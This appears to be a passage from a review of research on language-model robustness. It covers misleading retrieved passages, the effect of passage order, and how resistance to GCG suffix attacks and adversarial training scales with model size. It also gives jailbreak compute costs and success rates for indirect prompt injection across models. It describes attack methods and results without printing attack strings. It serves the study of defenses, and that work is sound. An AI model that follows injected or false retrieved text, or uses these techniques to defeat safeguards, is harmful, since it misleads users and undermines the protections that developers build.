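The difference between an honest near miss and a false statement is clearest in a test from October 2026. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, wrote two misleading passages for each of 959 multiple-choice questions. If the question asks for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, one passage correctly gives the 2016 figure, and the other falsely gives that figure for 2015. Both point to the same wrong answer. The table shows how often three Qwen3 models chose it, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage:

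| Model | True passage about something else | False passage | The same true passage plus the correct one | False passage plus the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 63.7% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 70.9% | 0.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.6% | 85.4% | 0.8% | 27.5% |

When the correct passage was present, all three models almost always ignored the near miss. But the larger models followed the false passage more often, whether it appeared alone or beside the correct one. This may be because they make better use of whatever text they get, which is usually an advantage. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the larger models had answered more questions correctly to begin with, perhaps including some they were less sure of. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped them notice a conflict.

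The order of the passages also made a large difference. Across the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, a false passage misled the model 38.1% of the time when it came before the correct one and 3.9% of the time when it came after. A passage's position isn't evidence that it is true, so an attacker could gain a lot just by getting a false document ranked first.

### Model size and the attacker's budget

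Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how resistance to attack changes with model size. They trained models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the text. They often found this string with GCG, a gradient-based attack.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million. The attack's success rate rose smoothly with the computing power used for it, regardless of model size.

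Adversarial training, with 200 new attacked examples in each round, helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models still needed this training, but they reached the same resistance in fewer rounds, and so with fewer examples, although each round took more compute.

Training on random tokens helped much less. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. This is direct evidence from language models that random noise is a poor substitute for an attack found by search, and no better a substitute when the model is stronger. Even after training on GCG strings at the end of the text, no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning, much as SecAlign's model learned to rely on the position of injected commands.

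Howe and colleagues then asked how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. On the spam task, this grew roughly as a power of the defender's computing power:

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If *s* were 0.5, doubling the adversarial training would raise the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, and the defender would need four times as much training to double it. The attacker had this advantage at every model size. But larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of defense, so the defender could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued. The defender also trains the model only once, while the attacker in these tests had to search again for each text. An attacker who could reuse one successful string would need less compute.

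Whether a larger model is harder to attack also depends on the type of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that breaking a 7-billion-parameter model's safety rules with GCG took 20 times as much computing power as breaking a 0.5-billion-parameter model's, mostly because running the larger model takes 14 times as much. Ready-made prompts still worked on the larger model 94% of the time. For defenses against injected instructions, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) recommends reporting results over a range of attack budgets, because existing attacks can overcome trained defenses when given a larger budget.

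Tests of more capable models also show little connection between ability and resistance. Across the 19 models in *INFUSE*, the correlation between attack success and scores on a broad knowledge test was −0.28, which would account for only about 8% of the variation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a very capable model for its time. These rates again had only a weak relationship with capability.

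Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But a developer could have inferred little from a model's general ability about how well it resists injected instructions.
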